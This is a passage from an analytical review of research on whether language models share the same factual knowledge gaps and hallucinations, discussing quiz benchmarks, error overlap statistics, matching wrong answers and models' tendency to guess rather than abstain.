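Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open-weight models (7 to 70 billion parameters) from Europe, Asia and North America on TriviaRoomQA, a collection of questions from a French quiz website. The French part has 8,640 four-option questions. On 362 of them, or 4.2%, every model answered incorrectly.

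It is tempting to conclude that these are 362 facts that no model knows. But a model that knows nothing about a question still has a one-in-four chance of picking the right option. If all 30 models guessed blindly and independently, the probability that they would all miss a given question is:

> 0.75³⁰ ≈ 0.00018

Over 8,640 questions, that comes to 1.5 questions. The real models averaged 53% correct, so independent errors should have produced even fewer.

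Ignorance alone therefore can't explain the 362 questions that all 30 models missed, and something must have led the models away from the right option. Even if each model had only about a 2.3% chance of picking the right option, less than a tenth of the chance from blind guessing, all 30 would miss a given question only half the time.

The models may favour the same wrong options. Quiz writers choose wrong options that sound plausible, and models with similar general knowledge may choose the same one. One question was about what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, got from a merchant. Only four models answered correctly, fewer than the seven or eight expected from blind guessing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer.

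Suppose, as an extreme case, that models that do not know an answer all choose the same option, and that this option has a one-in-four chance of being right. They would then all miss three-quarters of the questions that none of them knew. About 480 such questions, or 5.6% of the test, would be enough to produce the 362 shared misses.

The answer key may also be wrong. Mosolova and Seddah did not check every answer independently, and keys in more carefully vetted tests contain doubtful entries. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models missed 6 of 46 questions from the science test GPQA. The key listed B as the answer to one of the six, but every model answered D.

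Most answers in the quiz's answer key are probably right, since giving one model a web search tool raised its accuracy from 47% to 79%. But that average doesn't show whether the key is right on the 362 questions in particular.

The scoring method could also explain why the models missed the same facts. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the text of each option and counted the most probable option as the model's choice. This probability depends on the wording as well as the fact. Without an adjustment for length, for example, long options are at a disadvantage because each extra word fragment multiplies the total by another probability, which usually lowers it. All 30 models would then tend to reject the same correct answers.

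Because of these problems, the 362 questions probably include some that models could have answered in another format. But the count also leaves out most of the questions to which no model knew the answer. If 30 models guess independently, at least one will nearly always guess correctly, which removes the question from the count.

The share of questions that every model missed was 7.2% in the programming category, 6.2% in music, 5.6% in both food and brands, 0.6% in history and zero in mathematics. The 362 questions that every model missed include the colour of the label on a bottle of Delirium Tremens, a Belgian beer, and the location of a pigeon's uropygial gland. Few pages would state the label's colour, so rarity may explain why the models missed it. Rarity is a less convincing explanation for the gland, which is at the base of the tail, as in most birds, because many pages about birds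 mention it.

The six topics with the lowest average scores included French cheeses, the explorer Mike Horn and the tennis player John McEnroe. On these topics, the models' average was close to guessing even for questions labelled as suitable for beginners. Five French speakers did better on the same questions, and their scores fell gradually as the questions got harder. McEnroe is famous, so this looks like another case of models missing obscure facts about famous people. However, the researchers picked these topics because the models did badly on them, which makes the gap between models and people look larger.

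### Overlap within and across model families

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models in Arabic on 827 questions, and people judged the answers. The hallucination rates are shares of all answers, and saying "I don't know" doesn't count as a hallucination. The overlaps between models therefore cover false answers rather than all misses.

Alansari and Luqman report the Jaccard similarity for each pair of models. The last two columns below are calculations from their published rates.

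| Pair | Hallucination rates | Jaccard similarity | Expected by coincidence | Chance-corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B and Qwen3 235B | 61%, 59% | 69.8% | 43% | 0.57 |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 reasoning | 65%, 53% | 66.8% | 41% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 | 58%, 55% | 65.8% | 39% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33%, 36% | 61.6% | 21% | 0.68 |

In all four pairs, the two models' errors overlap well above chance. The Claude pair has the lowest Jaccard similarity but ranks near the top after correcting for chance, because two models with so few errors would rarely err on the same questions by accident. Sonnet hallucinated on about 79% of the questions on which Opus did, compared with 36% of all questions.

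GPT-5 had the lowest overlap with most other models, with a Jaccard similarity often below 35%. It hallucinated on 25% of the questions, while Noon, an Arabic model, hallucinated on 85%. Even if all of GPT-5's errors were among Noon's, their Jaccard similarity could not exceed 30%. GPT-5 does fail on fewer questions, as Alansari and Luqman conclude, but the low overlap is poor evidence for their claim that those questions are more distinctive.

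The same problem affects comparisons with better models. A Jaccard similarity of 35% between GPT-5 and Qwen3 80B would mean that Qwen also hallucinated on about 89% of the questions GPT-5 hallucinated on. GPT-5's errors could therefore be mostly a subset of the weaker models' errors, as the capacity argument predicts, even when the Jaccard similarity is low.

These results are only weak evidence about rare entities. About 45% of the questions are general factual ones, such as where the village of al-Tanjara is. Many of the rest are puzzles, misconceptions or questions with false premises, such as when to beware of vampires. Two models can both do badly on trick questions without having the same gaps in their knowledge.

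### How filtering for difficulty changes the overlap

Researchers often drop questions that are easy for models, since a test that every model passes can't separate good models from bad ones. Alansari and Luqman selected 327 of the HalluScore questions by keeping only those on which at least three of the same 17 models had hallucinated. They wrote the other 500 to target the weaknesses they had seen.

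An example with three models shows what such a filter does. Suppose each model misses 20% of 1,000 questions, entirely independently:

| Number of models that miss the question | Questions |
|---|---|
| None | 512 |
| One | 384 |
| Two | 96 |
| Three | 8 |

On the full set, any two models share 40 of the 360 questions that at least one of them misses, a Jaccard similarity of 11%. If we keep only the questions that at least two models missed, 104 remain. Each pair still has its 40 shared misses, but the filter has removed most of the questions that only one of the two missed. This raises the similarity to 38%, and the share of questions that all three models miss from 0.8% to 7.7%, even though the models are as unrelated as before.

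Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of this kind of filter. On the 104 remaining questions, each model misses 69%, so the usual formula would predict a similarity of 53% by chance. The observed 38% would make the models look less alike than chance. The corrected figures for HalluScore could therefore be too low or too high. The bias in raw overlaps and in counts of questions that every model missed is more predictable, because the filter raises both.

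### Shared weaknesses by region

Models from many developers are less accurate about the same parts of the world. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 statistics, such as population and access to electricity, for about 200 countries. It measured error as the difference between the model's number and the World Bank's, divided by the larger of the two, so an answer of 8 million for a population of 10 million has an error of 0.2.

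The average error was about 0.32 for North America and for Europe and Central Asia, and about 1.5 times as high for Sub-Saharan Africa. All 20 models had regional gaps. Asking for the same statistics everywhere removes one source of bias, although some answers are still easier to guess for rich countries. For example, nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a guess of "100%" will be close.

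Later tests also find regional gaps. *TiEBe* (2025) contains more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and every model tested recalled substantially more about some regions than others. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) reports that every model was better at checking statements from the Global North than from the Global South. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian subjects. But North American subjects make up 78% of that test, so the results for other regions depend on far fewer questions.

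In TriviaRoomQA, by contrast, models from Europe, Asia and North America all did worst on questions about Europe, with group averages of 44–53%, compared with 52–61% for Africa. Mosolova and Seddah think this is because many of the African questions are about ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones include French cheeses and forgotten comedians. A region's score therefore depends heavily on how obscure its questions are.

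Regional averages are also weaker evidence of shared gaps than comparisons of individual questions, because two models that each miss half of the questions about Africa could miss the same half or opposite halves. The averages do show that models are weak on mostly the same regions, which fits the idea that web corpora have little text about those places.

### Models with different languages and sizes

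Training in another language seems to change what a model can answer. Mosolova and Seddah gave the models 3,300 questions in six languages. LLäMmlein, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on German, scored 46% in German and 36–43% in the other languages. Minerva, trained on Italian and English, scored 44–45% in those two and 34–38% in the rest. Among models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, those from a given continent also tended to do best on questions about that continent. The pattern was less clear when larger models were included.

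A fact can also be available to a model in one language but missing in another. On average, models answered 52% of the questions correctly in some languages but not in others. Some of this must be luck, since a model guessing blindly in all six languages would get such a mixed result 82% of the time. But Gaber and colleagues also found in training experiments that little knowledge passes between languages, so two models could share a gap in English but not in Dutch.

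Models of similar ability can make more similar errors than models from the same developer. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. These models judged claims against evidence they had been given, so the result is about judgement more than memory. Still, it suggests that a model from another developer may not fill the first one's gaps.

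Some gaps are not shared, even among leading models, as in the earlier example of the Donald L. Conner House. One example isn't enough to tell how common this is.

### Three encyclopedias with few subjects in common

The strongest apparent evidence that models know different things comes from letting them choose their own subjects. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B write encyclopedias from memory. Each model began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marked the names in it that deserved their own articles. The names that passed a filter joined a queue, and the model wrote about each in turn, adding more names as it went.

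Saeed and Razniewski compared the first 120,000 or so articles from each model. Only 20,417 subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias, which is 7.3% of the subjects that appeared in any of them and about 17% of each model's own list. They conclude that the models' knowledge diverges.

The procedure alone could produce much of this divergence. A model writes about a subject only if an earlier article mentioned it, so a few different links near the start can lead to very different queues. The crawls also stopped long before the queues were empty. Both models had written about 120,000 articles, while DeepSeek had queued about 396,000 subjects and Llama about 498,000. A subject missing from Llama's encyclopedia may still have been in its queue.

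Saeed and Razniewski reject this explanation because an earlier study, Giordano and Razniewski's *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), found that changing the starting subject made no more difference than repeating the same crawl. But repeating the same crawl made a large difference in that study. When GPT-4.1-mini listed facts about ancient Babylon ten times, with the same starting point and the randomness setting at zero, the entities from two runs had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.33. Between runs with different models, it was 0.27.

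The 0.27 probably includes some pairs of runs by the same model, so the true difference between models may be slightly larger. Differences in wording reduce both figures, because "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" count as two entities. When the researchers accepted close matches, 58% of entities matched between repeated runs and 50% between models. By either measure, changing the model had much less effect than the low overlap between models suggests.

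Requiring a subject to appear in three lists lowers the overlap further. About 20% of the entities from three runs of GPT-4.1-mini appeared in all three, based on Giordano and Razniewski's figures. That isn't directly comparable with 7.3%, because the Babylon crawls covered one topic and ran until they had nothing left to add. But it shows that one model can produce three quite different lists without any change in what it knows.

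Repeated runs differed most on obscure subjects. The similarity between runs was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of the Babylon entities and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata. Two of ten runs produced the same seven facts about the "Celestial Bull", and the other eight produced none. If we compared one of those two runs with one of the other eight, we might mistake this variation for a difference in knowledge between two models.

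The encyclopedias show a similar pattern. In samples of 1,000, Wikipedia had articles on 94% of the subjects that all three models chose, but on only 71–72% of the subjects outside the shared set. The models may know different obscure subjects, or they may know much the same ones and each write about a different sample of them. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the project's website, acknowledge that leaving out a fact is no evidence that a model lacks it. A better test would be to ask Llama directly about the subjects that only DeepSeek wrote about.

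## Whether models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer

When Alansari and Luqman measured how much models' errors overlap, they counted an error as shared even if the two models gave different wrong answers. Whether two wrong answers match depends mostly on how many plausible answers the question has and whether one of them is an obvious guess.

### The chance of a match

Suppose two models both fail to recall where Joost Hemmelrik was born, and each guesses independently. The chance that both say Amsterdam is one model's probability of saying Amsterdam multiplied by the other's. Adding up these products over all the wrong answers gives the chance of a match:

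> chance of a match = p(Amsterdam) × q(Amsterdam) + p(Rotterdam) × q(Rotterdam) + …

Here p and q are the shares of each model's wrong answers that go to each place, so each set adds up to 100%. With some invented figures:

| Wrong birthplace | Model A | Model B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 50% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Rotterdam | 15% | 25% | 3.75% |
| Utrecht | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 25 other towns | 1% each | 1% each | 0.25% in total |
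| All wrong answers | 100% | 100% | 23% |

The models would give the same wrong birthplace 23% of the time, mostly because of Amsterdam.

Suppose two models are asked when a small museum opened, and both can narrow the date only to the twentieth century. If each model's guesses are spread evenly over the 99 wrong years, the chance that they match is about 1%. If half of each model's guesses fall on the ten years that end in zero, the chance rises to nearly 3%.

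The chance that two models give the same wrong answer cannot exceed the probability of either model's most common wrong answer. A model that gives a different answer on every try will therefore rarely agree with another model. For example, one model gave Kalai and colleagues three different wrong birthdays in three tries.

Many tests take only each model's most probable answer, which widens the contrast between the two questions. Both models would then always answer Amsterdam. For the museum, tiny differences in probability would decide which year each model gives, and those differences probably vary from model to model.

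### Multiple-choice tests

The largest comparisons use multiple-choice exams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time on average. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. Random choices would match 12.7% of the time, but the models matched 42.3% of the time.

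The two results are closer after adjusting for chance. Agreement was 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement on HELM, and 34% of the way on the Hugging Face leaderboard. The matching formula would give 60% agreement if every HELM question had one tempting wrong option that each model chose about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong.

Models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points more often on HELM, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. Sharing a basic architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models.

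This could mean that better models are converging on the same false beliefs, or it could result from which questions they still get wrong. A weak model misses many questions about facts it hasn't learned, and its choices on those may be close to random. A strong model's remaining errors will more often be on questions with a very plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and other strong models will tend to choose the same option.

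In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models in the study missed on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had chosen among them at random, the most popular wrong option would have attracted about 23% of the models. Its actual share was around 60% on a typical question and ranged from about 23% to 100%. Bradley found that mistakes in the answer key explain the most extreme cases of agreement.

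On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. Six of those seven questions were faulty, with either a wrong answer in the key or more than one correct option. Bradley thinks such faults are rare in the test as a whole, so they probably don't explain the more moderate agreement on the other questions.

In Bradley's study, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and this held for every pair. For a typical pair, the excess was 13 standard deviations, which is only six or seven percentage points because the two models both missed about 4,600 questions. The excess on the Hugging Face leaderboard was about 30 points, so the size of the effect must depend a great deal on which models researchers test and how they test them.

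### How fixed options raise agreement

Multiple-choice questions would make the same models' wrong answers match more often. If the question about the museum offered four years to choose from, random wrong answers would match one time in 3 instead of one time in 99. A plausible wrong option also gives the models an obvious guess, which an open question about a year does not.

A model can also favor an option because of its wording. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without their passages, 1,200 times each, with the three options in random order. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When Bradley removed the questions too and asked it to pick from the options alone, it still strongly preferred some of them.

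A preference like this does not depend on knowing the fact, and models that share it will appear to share a false belief. A shared preference may explain some of the 362 quiz questions that all 30 of Mosolova and Seddah's models missed.

### Free answers about rare facts

In Li's test, models write their own answers, which is closer to how people ask about obscure things. Li compared pairs of models on the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6. Among the questions that both models answered wrongly, excluding refusals, Li calculated how often they gave the same wrong answer. Li also calculated the Jaccard similarity between the sets of questions each model answered correctly, which measures how much the rare facts they know overlap.

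| Pair | Overlap in correct answers | Questions both answered wrongly | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 pro | 84% | 41 | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | 77% | 49 | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 | 50% | 21 | 33% |
| GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 | 72% | 48 | 8% |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 78% | 37 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 50% | 48 | 2% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 66% | 22 | 0% |

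When GPT-5 and GPT-5 pro were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than half the time. Li believes they are the same underlying model with different settings. Models from different developers almost never gave the same wrong answer. Among such pairs with at least ten questions that both models got wrong, the median rate of matching answers was zero and the mean was 2%.

Two models can know many of the same facts but rarely invent the same wrong answer. Grok 3 and Grok 4 overlap in their correct answers nearly as much as GPT-5 and GPT-5 pro, but they gave the same wrong answer only once in 37 questions. Models from different developers also know many of the same rare facts. The overlap in correct answers between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 was 56%, though part of that overlap comes from questions that nearly every leading model can answer.

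Li classes successive versions as *retrained* if they share fewer than 10% of their wrong answers, and all four steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 fall below that threshold. Li infers retraining from the answers because outsiders can't check how OpenAI made the models. But a low rate of shared wrong answers doesn't prove that two models learned their facts separately. Nemotron 70B is a publicly documented descendant of Llama 3.1 70B, and their correct answers overlap by 81%, yet they gave the same wrong answer to only one of the 12 questions that both got wrong. Li suspects that further training changed how Nemotron words its wrong answers.

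### Why the rate was so low

The kinds of question in tiers 5 and 6 make it unlikely that two wrong models will give the same answer. About 60% of the questions come from Wikidata, and founding years are the largest category among Li's Wikidata questions. Models got 37–47% of the year questions wrong, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals, because almost any year looks plausible. The other 40% of the questions are about computer scientists, and two models that invent a paper as evidence will hardly ever invent the same title.

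The mean of 2% is about what the matching formula predicts for two models guessing at years. It is good evidence that models from different developers don't usually share a specific false date, but weak evidence about how often models agree on questions with an obvious guess.

Errors in the answer key can also create false matches. Li's original key gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gives 2017. Two models that both answered 2017 would have counted as sharing a wrong answer. Li corrected that question, but web checks confirmed only about 95% of Wikidata's founding years. Most pairs in the table have between 20 and 50 questions that both models got wrong, so a single mistake in the key could add two to five percentage points to a pair's match rate.

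### Unrelated models that do agree

Some pairs of models from different developers matched more often than the low overall rate. Out of roughly 14,000 pairs, more than 100 had at least ten shared errors and gave the same wrong answer on at least 20% of them. Many of these pairs could have reached 20% by chance. If every shared error had a 2% chance of matching, a pair with ten shared errors would still have at least two matches about 1.6% of the time, and there are thousands of pairs.

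That kind of luck can't explain the strongest cases. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave matching wrong answers to eight of 21 questions. If the chance of a match were 2% on each question, the odds against that would be more than 100 million to one. But the chance varies between questions, and a few with an obvious wrong guess or a faulty key would make this many matches much less surprising. Li doesn't treat this pair as evidence that one developer copied another.

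When ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, was compared separately with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen Max, it gave the same wrong answer as the other model on 36–50% of the questions both got wrong, although each comparison involved only 12 to 15 questions. Li suspects that Baidu trained ERNIE heavily on text written by several other models. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers also matched those of an unusual number of other developers' models, perhaps because many of those developers used it to write training text.

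If models train on synthetic text, they can learn another model's random guess as a fact. Suppose a model invents 1931 as the year a museum opened, and its answer ends up in the training data for another developer's model. The second model may then learn 1931 just as it would learn a true date, which would make the two models agree far more often than if they had guessed separately.

### Invented names for software packages

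Programmers install *packages*, ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries. When a model writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Security researchers study this because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

Most invented names seem to be peculiar to one model. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 16 models produced 205,474 distinct invented names, 81% of which came from only one model. A model can still consistently repeat a name that no other model invents. In ten reruns of 500 of the prompts, 43% of the invented names came back every time.

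Churilov repeated the experiment with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, using about 40,000 prompts for each. The models invented 2,282 distinct names. The average Jaccard similarity between two models' lists was 0.22, which means about 36% of the names on one list would also be on the other if the lists were equally long. The closest pair, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, shared 344 names out of 1,005.

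All five models invented the same 104 names. These make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names, but by Churilov's counts they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times that a model named a non-existent package, or 42%. Counting each distinct name once, as the 81% figure does, therefore makes the models look more different than they are in practice.

These figures aren't comparable with Li's 2%. Churilov pooled each model's names across all prompts, so a name counts as shared even if two models invented it in response to different requests. Larger samples also give each name more chances to appear on both lists.

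The overlap is still far too large to be coincidence, given how many names are possible. Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which then ends up in every model developer's training text. Models may also extend a naming pattern too far. For example, the web framework Ember has components with names like @ember/service that programs can use but nobody can install separately. Models try to install them anyway. In both cases, the models share an obvious guess, as with Amsterdam.

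### Questions about invented concepts

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models agree about things that don't exist. They had 13 models from four families write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 subjects, from physics to religion, and mark one of the four options as correct. Each model then answered all the questions, with the options in a new order.

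The concepts were fictional, so the models could not have known the answers. Blind guessing would have matched the marked answer 25% of the time, but the models matched it on 54% of the questions they answered. This rose to 86% when the writer first wrote a paragraph about the concept and based the question on it, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph.

The questions contained some clues. When the model writing a question had produced a paragraph first, the marked answer was often the longest option. Zhou and colleagues tried to guess the answers to 340 questions themselves and did much worse than any of the models, so the models must have used signals that people don't easily notice. Models tended to do best on questions written by models in their own family, and older models such as GPT-NeoX 20B couldn't guess the answers at all.

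The experiment shows that models from different developers make similar judgments about which statement sounds right, but not that they would invent the same statement unaided. Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing this with four open models. They measured the probability each model gave each option as a free answer, when it couldn't see the other three. On the questions written without a paragraph, the most probable option was the marked one only about a third of the time, so much of the agreement depended on seeing the options side by side.

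The wording of an invented concept also gives a model more clues than an obscure name does. The name of a made-up law of physics usually hints at the law's content, while Joost Hemmelrik's name hints only at his country. A model could therefore do well on these questions and still not name the same town as other models when asked about Hemmelrik.

### How a common association replaces a rare fact

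Models seem most likely to share a wrong answer when part of the question strongly suggests it. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

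Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the Wikipedia articles that mention one term and those that mention another. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the ACM was about eight times that between "computer scientist" and the American Academy. Adve's name had hardly any overlap with either organization. The general term was therefore strongly associated with the ACM, and the name did little to correct this.

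One example can't establish the cause, but in the same study, four models also answered each SimpleQA question ten times. The more often the things named in the question and answer appeared in the same articles, the more consistently a model repeated its answer and the higher the confidence it reported. Under the matching formula, two models can agree often only if each answers consistently. If two developers' corpora both link computer scientists to the ACM, both models will tend to answer "ACM" when they don't know the correct answer.

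Wang and colleagues trained small models on invented people whose surnames predicted attributes such as birthplace, and varied how strongly the two were linked. The stronger the link, the more often the models gave the birthplace that matched the surname when asked about people who weren't in the training text. If surnames predicted birthplace correctly 90% of the time, two such models would agree on nearly everyone they had never seen, and would give the same wrong birthplace for about one in ten of them.

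This experiment supports the idea that associations fill gaps more than the idea that they override facts a model has stored. Accuracy on people who were in the training text also fell as the link strengthened, but almost entirely because the models answered "I don't know" too often. The researchers had trained them to give that answer about people who were not in the training text. The models gave hardly any wrong answers about people they had learned.

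In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied overriding more directly. They trained models on common and rare statements that shared most of their wording. For example, if "Happy New Year" is far more common than "Happy Groundhog Day", a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year", although that phrase never appears in the training text.

Zhang and colleagues made one statement between 2 and 100 times more common than another. The rate at which the common answer replaced the rare one rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio, so going from 2 to 10 had about the same effect as going from 10 to 50. The common answer also replaced the rare one more often when the distinctive words made up a smaller part of the prompt. For example, in a question about where the Dutch organ builder Joost Hemmelrik was born, only the name distinguishes him from other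 Dutch organ builders.

Larger models made this kind of mistake more often, which seems inconsistent with their better scores on rare facts. The main experiments used a small training set of randomly chosen word fragments, so the effect of model size may not be the same in models trained on ordinary text. Real facts also come with other clues, which larger models may use better.

Leading models sometimes answer from a familiar association even when they can recall facts that contradict it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models in eight configurations on 2,925 questions where a familiar association points to the wrong answer. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% when the question gave only names. Many errors remained even when the model had correctly answered separate questions about the facts it needed. Two models could therefore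 give the same wrong answer even if both have stored the facts needed to correct it.

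## Whether models admit ignorance or guess, and on which questions

Two models can give the same wrong answer only if both answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three small models that got nearly the same share of questions right, between 30% and 32%. Among questions about events after the models' training data ended, Llama 3.2 3B failed 487 and declined to answer 475 of those, or 97.5%. Qwen3 1.7B declined only about a third of the ones it failed, and Gemma 2 2B was in between. Since the models had similar accuracy, a difference in how much they knew can't explain this.

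### A test that penalises wrong answers

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that measures this behaviour in leading models. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each has a short, exact answer. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The researchers tried the questions on models from several developers and used the results to keep the test difficult.

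The models have no search tools. The instructions tell them to give just the answer, but to say clearly if they don't know, because admitting this is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that admits ignorance counts as not attempted, even if it then suggests a few possible answers.

Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't get right), the test reports an index:

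> index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

At the launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, respectively. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5 answered 39 correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the other 61, or about 49, so its index was about 39 − 49 = −10. The table shows the same calculation for four models, using rounded percentages.

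| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed wrong on about ten more questions in every hundred.

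A model can have a low hallucination rate because it declines many questions, even if the answers it gives are unreliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower rate than GPT-5 because it declined most of the questions. But when the models did answer, Haiku was right about 42% of the time and GPT-5 about 44%, leaving aside partly correct answers. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and an index score of zero, and that score would have placed it fourth out of the 36 models at launch. On a later version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%.

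### How the results have changed

The latest results, from October 2026, are on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy for current models, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the launch. The highest accuracy is now 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1. The same model scored 67% on the earlier version, so the change of questions doesn't explain the rise since the launch. But part of the rise may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They used models from 2025 to check that the test was difficult, which would tend to lower those models' scores more than those of later models.

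The top models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These two figures imply that it gets about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and declines most of the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 has an index of 46. With 68 right answers per 100, it must give about 22 wrong ones, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. (The Claude figures may include some answers from another model. When the earlier Claude Fable 5 took the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8.)

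Hallucination rates can also differ greatly between a developer's successive models. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, although its index was 7 points better.

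AA-Omniscience tests expert knowledge but doesn't record how common each fact is. A software library's documentation may be all over the web, while an old court case may appear on only a few pages. The test can show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but not whether it guesses more on rare facts. Head-to-Tail gives better evidence on this. GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about obscure entities than about famous ones, while Llama 2 gave more.

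### Questions about things that don't exist

Another approach is to ask about names that no model can know. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created more than 62,000 names of non-existent things by recombining parts of real names. For entities, they combined common patterns such as "Battle for" with a more specific word or phrase from another name, producing names like "Battle for Wagner". For technical terms, they swapped or blended words, producing terms like "entermolecule chemistry". They then discarded any name that appeared in a 2.3-trillion-token version of Dolma.

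The researchers asked whether each thing existed, what its name meant, and when and where it originated or took place. A response counted as a hallucination unless it abstained, which included saying that the thing doesn't exist. The hallucination rate here is therefore a share of all questions.

Six widely used open models answered the full set of questions. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73.3% of them, Mistral 7B on 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 7B on 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%. These models are all fairly small, but their hallucination rates differ by up to a factor of ten.

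The wording of the question also made a large difference. The table shows hallucination rates for a sample of invented entities.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
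| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 4% | 58% | 38% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

When asked whether an invented event had happened, GPT-OSS almost never answered that it had. But when asked where the event took place, it usually named a place. A question like "Where did the Battle for Wagner take place?" assumes that the battle happened, and many models answer as if it did.

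Larger models didn't consistently hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination generally fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion. Llama 3 70B also hallucinated more than Llama 3 8B on most kinds of question. Accuracy, by contrast, rises fairly steadily with size. Size itself may not explain the hallucination results, because a developer can also train the larger and smaller models in a family differently.

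Models that reason before answering did worse than most others, except when asked directly whether something exists. GPT-OSS had lower rates at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one, so more reasoning didn't make it worse. However, at the higher settings it often ran out of space before answering, and the results include only the responses it finished.

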